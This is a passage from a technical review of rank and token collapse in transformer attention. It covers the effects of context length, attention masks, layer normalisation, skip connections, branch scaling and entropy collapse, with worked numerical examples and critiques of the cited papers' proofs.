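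Dong and colleagues then fed the layer's predictions back in as its next input, which made it a looped transformer. Without a skip connection or a feedforward part, the two points left their arcs and moved towards each other. The collapse slowed as the layer's width rose from 32 to 128, and at 128 it was hardly visible. They attribute the slowing to the larger weight norms of wider layers at initialisation, which weaken the bound.

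Adding a feedforward part or a skip connection stopped the collapse or greatly slowed it. But the skip connection also tended to hold the points in place, so keeping the two points apart was not enough to make the predictions accurate.

The two-token example suggests why a layer with almost no error in a single step can still fail when repeated. The points lie opposite each other, so their average is zero, as in the example. To keep them apart, the value weights must exactly offset the averaging. With a value weight of 2, this happens only at a gap of 1.48, and the balance is unstable. A gap that starts 1% smaller shrinks to 0.02 after six layers, because a smaller gap makes the attention more uniform, which shrinks the gap further. Small prediction errors in the experiment could have grown in the same way.

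### Accuracy by path length

The last experiment tested whether trained networks rely mainly on short paths. Dong and colleagues trained six-layer networks on three tasks. In the first, the network memorised a random binary label for each token in 500 English sentences. In the second, it sorted sequences of eight letters. In the third, it identified which of ten points in the plane lie on their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

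Dong and colleagues trained the complete networks. They then picked random sets of paths of the same length, summed their outputs and used the normalised sum to make predictions. They repeated this five times for each setting.

Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorisation, 0.6 for sorting and 0.65 for the convex hull. Longer paths did little better than guessing, although the difference was less clear for the convex hull, where the results for long paths also varied more. The path of length 0, which guarantees the token spread in the lower bound, carried no useful information for these tasks on its own, probably because it cannot combine information from different tokens.

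The pattern fits rank collapse along long paths, but the experiment measured accuracy, not rank. Training adjusted only the sum of all the paths, so long paths may have made small corrections that are useless without the short ones. Short paths may also be easier to train, in which case the network would rely on them even if the long ones kept their rank. Measuring the token spread of each path's output alongside its accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

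## Long contexts, masks and layer normalisation in self-attention

The cubic-rate theorem assumes a fixed number of tokens that all attend to one another, and no layer normalisation. Most language models process long texts, use a mask so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and rescale every token's vector in every layer. Longer contexts make attention average more evenly. Masks slow the collapse and change what the tokens converge to, and normalisation can prevent the collapse for some weights.

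### Averaging over more tokens

Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a single untrained attention layer as the number of tokens, T, grows. The key and query weights are random, and the input tokens have length one and are at right angles to each other. The attention matrix keeps its eigenvalue of 1 however long the context is, but according to their theorem the second-largest singular value shrinks:

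s₂ ≈ 2σ/√T

Here σ is the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean. The second eigenvalue is at most this large in absolute value.

Each attention weight equals 1/T plus a random deviation of about σ/T. The constant part is a rank-one matrix with singular value 1. If the deviations are independent, they form a T × T matrix whose largest singular value is about 2√T × σ/T = 2σ/√T, which is roughly the second singular value of the attention matrix. For a product of L independent attention matrices, the second singular value is at most about (2σ/√T)ᴸ, so rank collapses faster with depth when the context is longer. Nait Saada and colleagues call the effect of context length "rank collapse in width".

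The proof treats the scores as independent, which is not quite right, because the score matrix is the product of a T × d_qk matrix and a d_qk × T matrix. Its rank is therefore at most d_qk, the length of the query and key vectors. If d_qk stays fixed while the context grows, and the scores have variance one, the second singular value of the attention matrix levels off near 1/√d_qk instead of falling to zero. For a typical length of 64, that is 0.125. The gap between the first two singular values remains large, but it stops widening beyond some context length.

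### How much one layer erases

Nait Saada and colleagues prove that the stable rank of XXᵀ tends to one, where X is the layer's output. This is weaker than their description of the tokens as converging to a single point within one layer. The singular values of XXᵀ are the squares of those of X, so the largest is further ahead of the rest in XXᵀ than in X. The stable rank of X tends to 1 + σ², and the cosine between two tokens tends to 1/(1 + σ²).

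If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, σ² is about 1.72, so the stable rank of X is about 2.7 and the cosine is 0.37. The shared direction is much stronger than any other single direction, but the other T − 1 directions together outweigh it. A second layer with an independent attention matrix does merge the tokens, by averaging out the remaining deviations.

| Context length | Second singular value, independent scores | Cosine after one layer | Cosine after two layers |
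|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.37 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.37 | 0.9997 |

The stated speed of convergence also needs correcting. Nait Saada and colleagues say that after one layer, their stable rank differs from one by order T⁻³. The proof assumes that the largest singular value of X grows in proportion to T, but another theorem in the same paper gives growth in proportion to √T. With √T, the difference is of order 1/T.

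One layer can be enough when the input tokens have something in common, because averaging preserves the common part and shrinks the rest. If 1,000 tokens start with a cosine of 0.1 between each pair and the attention weights are as random as before, one layer raises the cosine to about 0.985.

### Removing the shared direction

Nait Saada and colleagues propose subtracting 1/T from every attention weight, as *Centered Self-Attention Layers* also does. This leaves only the deviations from uniform attention, and the stable rank then grows in proportion to T.

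The change also limits the growth of gradients. In the paper's model of L layers, the squared norm of the gradient for the value weights grows at least as fast as Tᴸ⁻¹ without the subtraction, but only in proportion to the length of the token vectors when the subtraction is applied. Without the subtraction, the gradients explode instead of vanishing because the model uses unusually large value weights, with variance one, to offset the shrinking caused by averaging.

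Subtracting 1/T works only if the attention weights differ enough from 1/T. If the key and query weights have variance 1/768 and the tokens have length one, the scores have a standard deviation of 1/768. The attention weights then differ from 1/T by about 0.13%, so the subtraction removes almost the entire output. Nait Saada and colleagues note that if attention is exactly uniform, the subtraction leaves nothing.

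They tested untrained language encoders on sentences from their own abstract. In RoBERTa, with vectors of length 768 and fewer than 512 tokens, the gap appeared even though the tokens were far from perpendicular. In TinyBERT, with vectors of length 312, they used contexts of more than 312 tokens and averaged the results over five runs. The stable rank again fell quickly towards one as the context grew.

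In simulated networks, the subtraction stopped this fall, but layer normalisation and skip connections, alone or together, did not. The subtraction also slowed the collapse with depth but did not prevent it. That collapse continued even when the attention matrix was replaced with the identity, because the random value matrices still multiply each other, as in a fully connected network.

Attention matrices for 200 tokens developed additional outlying eigenvalues in deeper layers. Removing all the outliers at every layer worked little better than removing one. None of these experiments included training, so they do not show that the subtraction improves a trained model.

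### Scaling the scores with context length

Another way to counter the averaging is to multiply the scores by a factor β that grows with context length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, calculated how large β must be when every pair of n tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ and the key, query and value matrices are the identity. Each token's score is then β with itself and βρ with every other token.

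With β = γ ln n, the token's own exponentiated score is n^γ, and the others add up to about n^(1 + γρ). These balance when γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below that threshold, one layer without a skip connection drives every cosine to one as n grows. Above it, each token attends almost only to itself and the cosines do not change. For ρ = 0.5 the threshold is γ = 2, and at that value one layer raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8. Without scaling (β = 1), a single layer on 1,000 tokens raises it from 0.5 to within a millionth of one.

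Chen and colleagues list several long-context methods that already scale attention scores by log n, including the one in the Qwen language models. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, scales them by (log n)².

The threshold depends on how the tokens are arranged. In the model above, no token has a close neighbour. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads the tokens evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, so the tokens nearest to any given query get closer as the context grows. Individual tokens then keep a noticeable share of the attention only if β grows at least as fast as n^(2/(d−1)).

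If β grows more slowly but still without limit, attention still averages only over tokens near the query, so tokens in different places keep different outputs when the value matrix is the identity. Models with random Gaussian scores have a third threshold, √(log n). Bruno and colleagues attribute the differences between the thresholds to the geometry of the competing scores.

### Masks and the first token

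A mask specifies which tokens each token may attend to. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) represents the mask as a graph with an arrow from token j to token i if i may attend to j. A centre is a token from which a path of arrows leads to every other token. The radius r is the smallest number of steps within which some centre can reach every other token.

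They assume that each token can attend to itself, that the key and query weights are bounded, and that the products of value matrices stay bounded. If the mask has a centre, the token spread after t layers is then at most

C(1 − εʳ)^(t/r)

where C is a constant and ε is a lower bound on every attention weight that the mask allows. The collapse is therefore at least exponential for causal masks, sliding windows and many other sparse patterns. A mask that splits the text into two halves with no attention between them has no centre, and each half can converge to its own vector.

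Under a causal mask, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. Because the first token attends only to itself, the others converge to it rather than to an average of the whole text. For example, suppose three tokens have the values 1, 0 and 0, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. After one layer the values are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, after two they are 1, 0.75 and 0.61, and after five they are 1, 0.97 and 0.94. If every text starts with the same special marker, full collapse would also make the outputs identical across texts.

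A causal mask also removes the cubic acceleration. Without a mask, the rows of the attention matrix become alike as the tokens do. With a mask, the second token can attend to two tokens and the third to three, so their rows differ even when all the tokens are identical. When the tokens are identical, the scores are equal, and the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/T, because the matrix is triangular and these are its diagonal entries. The last stage of the collapse is then ordinary power iteration with a ratio of 1/2, which a longer context does not lower.

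Local masks slow the collapse because the first token can influence distant tokens only through the tokens in between, over many layers. Suppose there are 128 tokens and each attends equally to every token its mask allows. A path starts at the last token and goes back one layer at a time, moving at random to one of the tokens that the current token attends to. Under a full causal mask, the path reaches the first token after 6.4 layers on average. If each token can attend only to itself and the one before it, the average is 254 layers.

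The bound in Wu and colleagues' theorem is far too loose to predict such numbers. If each of 128 tokens attends to itself and its two neighbours, the radius is 64 and ε is at most 1/3. The bound then guarantees a reduction of only about one part in 10³⁰ every 64 layers. With equal weights, the second eigenvalue is about 0.9998, so the slowest-decaying difference between tokens takes about 23,000 layers to fall to 1% of its initial size. No language model has nearly that many layers, but the same mask also slows the useful exchange of information between distant tokens.

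Wu and colleagues compared four masks in BERT, using 3,000 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. With attention layers alone, the token spread fell exponentially under all four, but more slowly under the more local masks. Making attention more selective also slowed the initial decline, mainly for masks with long-range attention and in the early layers.

They plotted the raw spread, so part of this decline may come from shrinking vectors. BERT's usual initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so each matrix multiplies the length of a typical 768-entry vector by about 0.55. The value and output matrices together would shrink the vector to about 31% of its length in each layer. But this would affect all four masks in the same way, so it does not explain the differences between them.

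### Does layer normalisation play a role?

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. They described it as subtracting the mean of each column of the token matrix and dividing the column by its standard deviation. Dividing the columns is the same as multiplying on the right by a diagonal matrix, which they merged with the value weights. Since multiplication on the right cannot increase the rank, they concluded that normalisation cannot help prevent collapse.

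Wu and colleagues point out that each token is a row of X, so normalisation scales rows. The diagonal scaling matrix D therefore multiplies from the left, and a layer computes DAXW, where A is the attention matrix and W the value matrix. This puts D between the attention matrices of successive layers, so it cannot be merged into the value weights. The rows of DA need not sum to one, so the all-ones vector, which is an eigenvector of A, is generally not an eigenvector of DA.

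The argument has a gap even for columns. Scaling columns in this way is batch normalisation with the tokens as the batch. It gives every feature a standard deviation of one across the tokens, so the token spread could not fall to zero. The merged weights would grow as the tokens became more alike, which violates the theorem's assumption of bounded weights.

In the two-token example from the previous section, one attention layer shrinks the values 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.1225 and −0.1225. RMSNorm scales each row, turning these values into 1 and −1, and does so again after every later layer, so the tokens never merge. They still lie on one line, however, so the example doesn't show whether RMSNorm can keep the rank above one.

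Layer normalisation does not prevent rank collapse for some weights. Wu and colleagues prove that the tokens still converge exponentially to one vector if the value matrices are orthogonal, the initial tokens are linearly independent, and the mask provides a path from every token to every other. Linearly independent tokens all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. An orthogonal matrix preserves the angles between them, attention pulls them towards one another, and normalisation changes only their lengths, so the cone that contains them narrows.

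### Two tokens that stay apart

Other value matrices can keep tokens in different directions. Wu and colleagues' smallest example uses a causal mask and two tokens with two coordinates each. The key and query weights are zero, so the second token attends equally to the first token and itself. The value matrix has rows (1, w) and (0, 1), with w > 1. When w = 2, it maps (p, q) to (p, 2p + q). Normalisation rescales each token to length one, which is equivalent to RMSNorm up to a constant factor.

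At each layer, the ratio q/p of the first token grows by 2. If p starts positive, the token therefore approaches (0, 1), which the value matrix leaves unchanged. Suppose that it has already arrived there. The second token then becomes

½(p, 2p + q + 1)

before normalisation. For its direction to stay the same with p not equal to zero, 2p + 1 must be zero. This gives p = −0.5 and q = ±0.866. The point with negative q attracts nearby tokens, and the other repels them. The table follows a second token that starts at (−0.8, −0.6).

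| Layer | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.80, −0.60) | (−0.80, −0.60) |
| 1 | (−0.55, −0.83) | (−0.40, −0.60) |
| 2 | (−0.51, −0.86) | (−0.20, −0.20) |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.10, 0.20) |
| 4 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.05, 0.50) |
| 10 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.001, 0.98) |

Without normalisation, averaging halves the second token's first coordinate at every layer. The value matrix uses this coordinate to push the second token away from the first, so the push fades and the two tokens merge. Normalisation restores the second token's length, so the push continues to cancel the first token's pull. This keeps the tokens apart for 150 of the 360 degrees of possible starting directions. From almost all the others, the second token merges with the first despite normalisation.

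The example needs a third coordinate if normalisation also subtracts the mean, as LayerNorm does. With two coordinates, LayerNorm can produce only (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie on one line.

Wu and colleagues extend the construction to any number of tokens. For a causal mask, they find a single set of weights with fixed points of every rank from one to the maximum. They also prove that a set of inputs with non-zero volume does not converge to rank one. They leave open whether similar fixed points exist without a mask.

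These are exact ranks, but the high-rank fixed points are close to rank one by other measures, such as stable rank. In the two-token example, the singular values are 1.37 and 0.37, so the stable rank is 1.07. To obtain fixed points of every rank at once, the construction uses a w at least as large as the number of tokens. With 128 tokens, the full-rank fixed point that Wu and colleagues write out then has a stable rank of at most 1.00006. Its tokens alternate between two almost opposite directions, so the token spread is large, but each token retains little information beyond a sign.

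In untrained BERT models with only attention and normalisation, the spread stayed well above zero even with 128 layers. In pretrained models, normalisation combined with the other components helped keep the spread stable. Complete pretrained transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, kept full exact rank, but the absolute cosines between tokens rose with depth.

### Exact rank at each step

Cirrincione argues instead that layer normalisation preserves rank exactly and therefore neither causes nor prevents collapse. The claim about rank is correct for the ordinary rank of the token matrix when normalisation adds no bias, with one exception. Dividing each row by a non-zero number and multiplying each column by a non-zero gain both preserve the rank. Subtracting each token's mean also preserves it, unless the all-ones vector is a linear combination of the tokens.

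Cirrincione also makes the claim for affine rank, the number of dimensions spanned by the differences between tokens. The theorem excludes some cases, such as parallel tokens of different lengths, which normalisation merges, but it can also fail in cases it doesn't exclude. For example, three tokens on a straight line that misses the origin have affine rank one. Normalisation can move them onto a circle, where no three points lie on a straight line, so their affine rank becomes two.

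Exact rank also does not measure how evenly the tokens are spread across directions. Dividing each of the tokens (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) by its length leaves their exact rank at 2 but raises their stable rank from 1.0001 to 2.

Cirrincione's result is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues, because the first concerns the exact rank after a single normalisation and the second concerns the limit of many layers. In the two-token example, the attention and value matrices are both invertible, so linearly independent tokens keep an exact rank of two at every finite depth, with or without normalisation. The smaller singular value tends to zero without normalisation, giving a limit of rank one, but with normalisation the limit can have rank two. Cirrincione's theorem therefore does not support the conclusion that normalisation cannot prevent collapse, and Wu and colleagues' example contradicts both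 that conclusion and Dong and colleagues' original claim.

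## Transformers with skip connections before training

With a skip connection, each token keeps its own vector and adds the attention average to it. Dong and colleagues proved that some choices of weights then preserve the differences between tokens at any depth. With random weights, these differences usually persist too, but the part that all tokens share keeps growing, and in a deep enough network it becomes much larger than the differences.

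### How the shared part grows

In 2022, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated how fast this happens in an untrained transformer. Each of their blocks has an attention branch of strength α₁ and a feedforward branch of strength α₂:

Z = X + α₁ · attention(X)

X′ = Z + α₂ · feedforward(Z)

The theory assumes uniform attention, where each of the n tokens gives every token a weight of 1/n. This assumption becomes exact as the number of entries in the query and key vectors goes to infinity, and simulations with about 512 entries per vector closely matched the theory. Moderately uneven weights change little, because each output still averages over many tokens, and the differences between these averages are small compared with the vectors on the skip path.

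Under uniform attention, the attention branch adds the same vector to every token, so each token's deviation from the mean is unchanged. The mean token x̄ becomes x̄ + α₁x̄W, where W is the random value matrix. The entries of W have mean zero and variance 1/d, where d is the width, so the two terms are perpendicular on average and the expected squared length of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + α₁² per layer. A feedforward branch without a nonlinear function enlarges the mean and the deviations by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

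This is close to power iteration, because the averaging matrix is the same at every layer and its dominant eigenvector is the all-ones vector. Each layer multiplies the size of the deviations relative to the mean by 1/√(1 + α₁²), which is about 0.71 when α₁ = 1. Without the skip connection, uniform attention would erase the deviations in one layer.

For n tokens of equal length at right angles to each other, the formulas of Noci and colleagues give a mean correlation after L layers of

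ρ = (r − 1)/(r − 1 + n), where r = (1 + α₁²)ᴸ

The correlation here is the expected inner product of two tokens divided by their expected squared length. The table shows this correlation for 128 tokens. The last column adds ReLU to the feedforward branch and uses the correlation map for wide layers from the section on fully connected networks.

| Layers | Strength 1 | Strength 1/√L | Strength 1, with ReLU |
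|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.012 | 0.999 |
| 24 | 0.99999 | 0.013 | 0.9999998 |

Noci and colleagues proved their results only for the linear case and point out that ReLU makes the collapse faster. The difference is large at ordinary depths, because ReLU makes perpendicular tokens positively correlated from the first layer on, and attention then amplifies the correlation. Tokens that start with a correlation of 0.1 also collapse sooner, reaching 0.88 after six layers in the linear model. A longer context delays the collapse of perpendicular tokens only slightly. With n tokens, their correlation passes one half after about log₂ n layers, or 7 layers for 128 tokens and 17 for 100,000.

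### Scaling the branches with depth

In their main theorem, Noci and colleagues show that the mean correlation tends to one as the depth L goes to infinity, if the branch strengths α₁ and α₂ are fixed and not zero. If α₁² and α₂² are instead constants divided by L, the mean correlation tends to a limit below one, unless all the tokens were aligned from the start.

The difference comes from the factor r, which grows exponentially with depth at a fixed strength. With scaled branches it is (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds e. The 128 perpendicular tokens therefore end with a correlation of at most 0.0133, and tokens that start at 0.1 end at no more than 0.24. The feedforward branch with ReLU raises the correlation further. Under the correlation map used in the table, the perpendicular tokens reach 0.32 in a six-layer network with scaled branches and about 0.38 in the limit of infinite depth.

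Scaling the branches by 1/√L keeps the tokens apart and, with random weights, keeps the sum of the branches about as large as the skip path. Scaling by 1/L would also keep the tokens apart, but the sum would then vanish as depth grows, and the untrained network would approach the identity. The 1/√L scaling also keeps the separation of singular values constant in linear networks with skip connections, and Everett finds that it makes the effective rank of the Jacobian at initialisation independent of depth.

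*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) makes the same recommendation and adds that dropout also prevents the correlation from reaching one. Dropout sets random entries of the activations to zero during training. If it drops each entry with probability 0.1, independently for each token, two identical vectors will have a cosine of about 0.9 afterward. But the differences it creates are noise unrelated to the tokens' content, and they disappear when dropout is switched off after training.

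### Why identical tokens stop attention from learning

The query and key weights affect a layer's output only through the attention weights. If all the tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector, so changing the attention weights doesn't change the output, and the gradients for the query and key weights are zero. Noci and colleagues prove this under uniform attention, but for identical tokens the argument works with any attention weights. If the tokens are parallel but differ in length, these gradients can be nonzero, because attention can still change the length of the average.

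The derivation, set out in an appendix to *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), also covers tokens that are merely similar. For random tokens whose entries have variance σ² and whose pairwise correlation is ρ, the expected squared sizes of the derivatives of the attention output are

queries: σ⁶ (1 − ρ)² d(n + d)(n − 1)/n

values: σ² d² (1 + ρ(n − 1))

With 128 tokens and a width of 512, the value and query derivatives are about the same size at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.9 the value derivative is nearly 100 times larger. The network can therefore still learn what information attention passes on, but it barely learns which tokens to attend to.

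A network could in principle recover from this. The tokens are not yet identical in the first layers, so those layers receive useful gradients, and their first updates could make the tokens in later layers more varied again. To test this, Noci and colleagues trained post-norm transformers with 6, 8, 12 and 24 layers to translate German into English, using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. At branch strength 1, deeper networks started with more closely aligned tokens and had more difficulty escaping that alignment during training. At strength 1/√L, initial alignment did not become a problem as depth increased. The comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment, because weaker branches also change the size of the gradients throughout the network.

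In a second experiment on the same task, Noci and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, which cannot enlarge the small query and key gradients. Their models had six encoder and six decoder layers, and they averaged the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, over five runs. A standard post-norm model reached 31.4. Removing the normalisation and scaling the branches by 1/√L raised this to 32.8. Also multiplying the attention scores by a constant, chosen to bring the query and value gradients closer in size, raised it to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of the post-norm model trained with Adam. At this depth, most of the gain therefore came from directly correcting the query and key gradients.

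### Small weights and layer collapse

Very weak branches keep the tokens apart, but the network may then not benefit from its depth. Alman and Song call this layer collapse, where a deep attention network gives nearly the same outputs as some single-layer network. They took the idea from Dong and colleagues' network with zero value weights, which preserves the token spread but does not use attention.

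Their theorem covers attention networks with skip connections and no feedforward layers. Suppose that no entry of any query, key or value matrix exceeds η in absolute value. Then there is a one-layer network S′ such that, for every input X, the outputs of the deep network S and of S′ satisfy

‖S(X) − S′(X)‖ ≤ O(η) · ‖X‖

where the norm is the largest entry in absolute value and O(η) means at most a constant times η. The proof removes one layer at a time. Small weights make attention outputs nearly the same for all tokens, and adding nearly the same vector to every token hardly changes the attention weights of the next layer.

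Alman and Song conclude that large weights, not skip connections, give attention networks their power, but the theorem is too weak to support that. For a fixed width, depth and number of heads, all the branches together change the input by at most a constant times η. A one-layer network with zero value weights returns its input unchanged, so it already satisfies the theorem's error bound. To show that additional layers contribute little, the error would have to be much smaller than the combined effect of the branches.

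The proof's conditions are also far from practice. One version requires inputs that shrink exponentially with depth, which normalisation rules out. The other requires η, the bound on the size of the weights, to be at most 1/(φHL) for H heads, L layers and inputs with entries up to φ. With 12 heads, 12 layers and φ = 1, no weight could exceed 0.007, but BERT's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. The limit should be even smaller, because the proof wrongly assumes that the largest entry of a matrix product never exceeds the product of the largest entries. Two matrices of width d filled with ones are a counterexample, since every entry of their product is d.

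Feedforward layers weaken the result further. Alman and Song remark that the proof extends to them, but the error then depends on the layers' Lipschitz constant. Even when the attention weights are small, the network can still use depth through its feedforward layers.

### Strengthening the skip connection

Instead of weakening the branch, a designer can multiply the skip path by a constant λ. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, analyse layers of the form

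Y′ = D(MYC + λY)

where D rescales each token to length one. In a transformer, M is the attention matrix and C the value matrix. In a state space model, M is a lower-triangular matrix that describes how each token depends on the earlier ones, and C is the identity. Because of the final rescaling, a positive λ has the same effect as dividing the branch by λ, so setting λ to √L amounts to the scaling of Noci and colleagues.

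The theorem gives a lower bound for any weights, not an average over random ones. It guarantees that the squared token spread keeps at least a fraction a of its value per layer, so at least aᴷ after K layers, if

λ² > a(SC_M + |λ|)²

Here C_M and S are the largest norms of M and C over all layers, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. The spread of the input must also exceed a threshold, which falls as λ grows.

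For a transformer with 128 tokens, a width of 768 and orthogonal value matrices, SC_M is at most 314. For a = 0.9, |λ| must then exceed 5,800, and over 12 layers the condition on the input raises this minimum to about 17 million. At that value, a layer has almost no effect. By comparison, √12 is about 3.5. Arangath Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is too conservative and that much smaller values of |λ| worked in their experiments.

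One of their examples makes it possible to follow the collapse exactly. In a state space layer with two tokens of length one, the first token keeps its direction. The second token y₂ becomes

(λ + 1)y₂ + (y₁ · y₂)y₁

before rescaling. The component of y₂ along y₁ thus grows by a factor of λ + 2 and the perpendicular component by λ + 1. This is power iteration with a ratio of (λ + 1)/(λ + 2), which is below one for every positive λ. At λ = 1, the perpendicular component falls to 1% of its relative size in 12 layers, and at λ = 100 in 468. A stronger skip connection therefore buys depth, but no fixed positive strength prevents the collapse. With λ = −3, the ratio is 2 and the tokens move towards a right angle, which fits the high token spread that ALBERT and Mamba-2 show at negative values.

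In Mamba-2, a gate multiplies each layer's output by a function of its input. Arangath Joseph and colleagues removed the gates from a pretrained model with two billion parameters and 64 layers, added a skip connection scaled by a factor λ, and ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts through it. The tokens collapsed even at the usual value of λ = 1, and stayed distinct only when |λ| was large enough. The original model, with its gates, did not collapse. Because the model's weights had adapted to the gates, the result does not mean that a Mamba model trained with ordinary skip connections would collapse.

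They also let λ vary during training in two transformer and two state space architectures, on an image task and a memory task. Accuracy did not fall, and in some cases it improved.

### When attention locks on to arbitrary tokens

Larger query and key weights make attention more selective, which reduces the averaging. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) shows that in an untrained network, larger weights replace rank collapse with another failure called entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on a few tokens that happen to score highly under the random weights.

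The attention scores have standard deviation β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens, and the width and T go to infinity. For perpendicular tokens normalised to a mean square of one, the transition is at β = √2. Below this value, very many scores contribute to the sum of their exponentials, and above it a few of the largest scores make up most of the sum. The largest of T normally distributed scores is about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the mean, so its exponential is about T^(√2 β). The expected sum of all T exponentials is T^(1 + β²/2), and the two exponents are equal at β = √2. When the tokens have correlation ρ, the threshold rises to √(2/(1 − ρ)), because similar tokens receive similar scores.

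A layer without a skip connection turns all positively correlated tokens into the same vector below the threshold, but preserves some of their differences above it. At β = 1.8, for example, it raises a correlation of 0.1 to 0.39 rather than to 1. At this β, however, the squared attention weights in each row add up to 0.21 for perpendicular tokens, which corresponds to attending to about five tokens regardless of text length. A skip connection does not broaden this attention, since it preserves the tokens without changing which of them attention selects.

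Giorlandino and Goldt trained one-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a range of values for β. Models with small initial weights learned to spread their attention usefully. In models with large initial weights, attention stayed locked on a few tokens and learning was poor, although a lower learning rate partly helped. The transition is gradual in practice, and they expect deviations from the theory to begin at about half the threshold. Ordinary networks start far below the threshold. With 1,024 tokens, it corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of 3.7, whereas the usual initialisation in their experiments gives β ≈ 0.02. This supports the assumption of uniform attention for networks with standard weights.

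Giorlandino and Goldt prove that for infinitely long texts, the query and key gradients vanish at all values of β below the threshold, the safe side. This happens even if the tokens are all different, because uniform attention averages away the useful signal. They argue that this does not rule out training at these values, because the result holds only at the first step. The skip connections pass gradients back to the token embeddings, and once training changes these embeddings, the tokens no longer have the regular arrangement that the proof needs.

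### A map for a 60-layer BERT

Combining attention, skip connections, normalisation and ReLU feedforward layers gives a simple procedure for tracking the tokens' average squared length and average inner product through a network. Giorlandino and Goldt used it to map which initial settings let a 60-layer post-norm BERT learn. The map's axes are β and α, where α is the strength of the skip connection around attention. Entropy collapse occurs when β is above √2. Below that, rank collapse occurs if α is too small for the network's depth, and otherwise the network is trainable.

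The paper checks the map by training models of width 600 on TinyStories for one pass through the data. The cosines in the table come from running the paper's procedure with the published settings on tokens that start perpendicular.

| Skip strength α | Cosine, layer 12 | Cosine, layer 30 | Cosine, layer 60 | 60-layer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.9995 | failed |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.93 | succeeded |
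| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.73 | succeeded |

The network with α = 1.5 learned even though its tokens ended with a cosine similarity of 0.93, so training does not require tokens to stay far apart. The network that failed to learn had nearly identical tokens throughout its last 20 layers. Tokens collapse more slowly here than in the calculation for Noci and colleagues' model because the value weights have a variance of 0.2/d instead of 1/d, which weakens the attention branch.

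To study entropy collapse, Giorlandino and Goldt used models with 12 layers and β = 1.8, so that depth could not cause a failure. These models failed at all three skip strengths.

The required skip strength keeps rising with depth. With ReLU, no fixed setting of the standard architecture stops the cosine from approaching one as depth grows. With tanh and large feedforward weights, the feedforward layers can push tokens apart as fast as attention pulls them together, and the cosine then settles below one. But those weights also make gradients explode with depth, as batch normalisation with Gaussian weights does in fully connected networks.

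Giorlandino and Goldt also tested subtracting 1/T from every attention weight to avoid rank collapse without a stronger skip connection. Nait Saada and colleagues had proposed this but tried it only in untrained networks. In a 30-layer post-norm model with α = 1, training on TinyStories succeeded with the subtraction and failed without it. At standard initial weights, the subtraction removes almost all of the attention branch's output, so the network starts out close to one with no attention. The branch's output grows only as training makes attention selective. The run lasted half a pass through the data, and Giorlandino and Goldt call it preliminary.

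The theory assumes that every token attends to all the others. Under a causal mask, the first tokens average over too few others for its predictions to hold. In a 50-layer causal model with texts of about 200 tokens, the predictions held closely for the last 50 tokens, so rank collapse in such a model first appears among the later tokens.

### Finite depth and exact rank

Dong and colleagues describe skip connections as preventing rank collapse, while Noci and colleagues describe them as delaying it. Both descriptions fit a network with uniform attention and no feedforward layers. The raw token spread never changes, but the correlation between tokens approaches one as depth increases, staying below one at any finite depth.

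How severe the collapse appears depends as much on the measure as on the depth. The next table describes the 128 perpendicular tokens at branch strength 1, without feedforward layers, assuming that the common part grows at its average rate and is perpendicular to the deviations. The deviations contribute 127 singular values that stay at 1, and the common part contributes one equal to 2^(L/2).

| Layers | Correlation | Exact rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
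|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 128 | 119 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 128 | 47 | 1.03 |
| 24 | 0.99999 | 128 | 1.3 | 1.00001 |

At 12 layers, the stable rank indicates complete collapse, but the effective rank is still in the dozens. Arangath Joseph and colleagues reject the exact rank as a measure because it never changes, since the output of a network of finite depth has full rank with probability one.

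Cirrincione's theorem states that, for fixed weights, skip connections raise the exact rank for almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. However, "almost every" is defined over the space of all matrices, where those below full rank already have measure zero, so the theorem as stated would hold even if the rank never rose for any of them. The rank does not rise in the most important case, when tokens are identical, because attention adds the same vector to each and they remain identical.

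Rounding also limits exact rank. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a number format with a precision of roughly one part in 256. In the example, the differences between tokens shrink to 1/256 of the common part after 23 layers, so bfloat16 rounding would begin to erase them at that depth, which many language models exceed.

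## How normalisation placement and the design of the skip path affect rank

Rank collapse makes tokens alike in attention layers, but in feedforward layers the main risk is that the Jacobian loses rank. This loss of rank depends on the branch-to-skip ratio, and the placement of the normalisation determines how that ratio changes with depth. Everett worked this out for untrained networks made only of feedforward blocks.

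### How a skip connection restores rank

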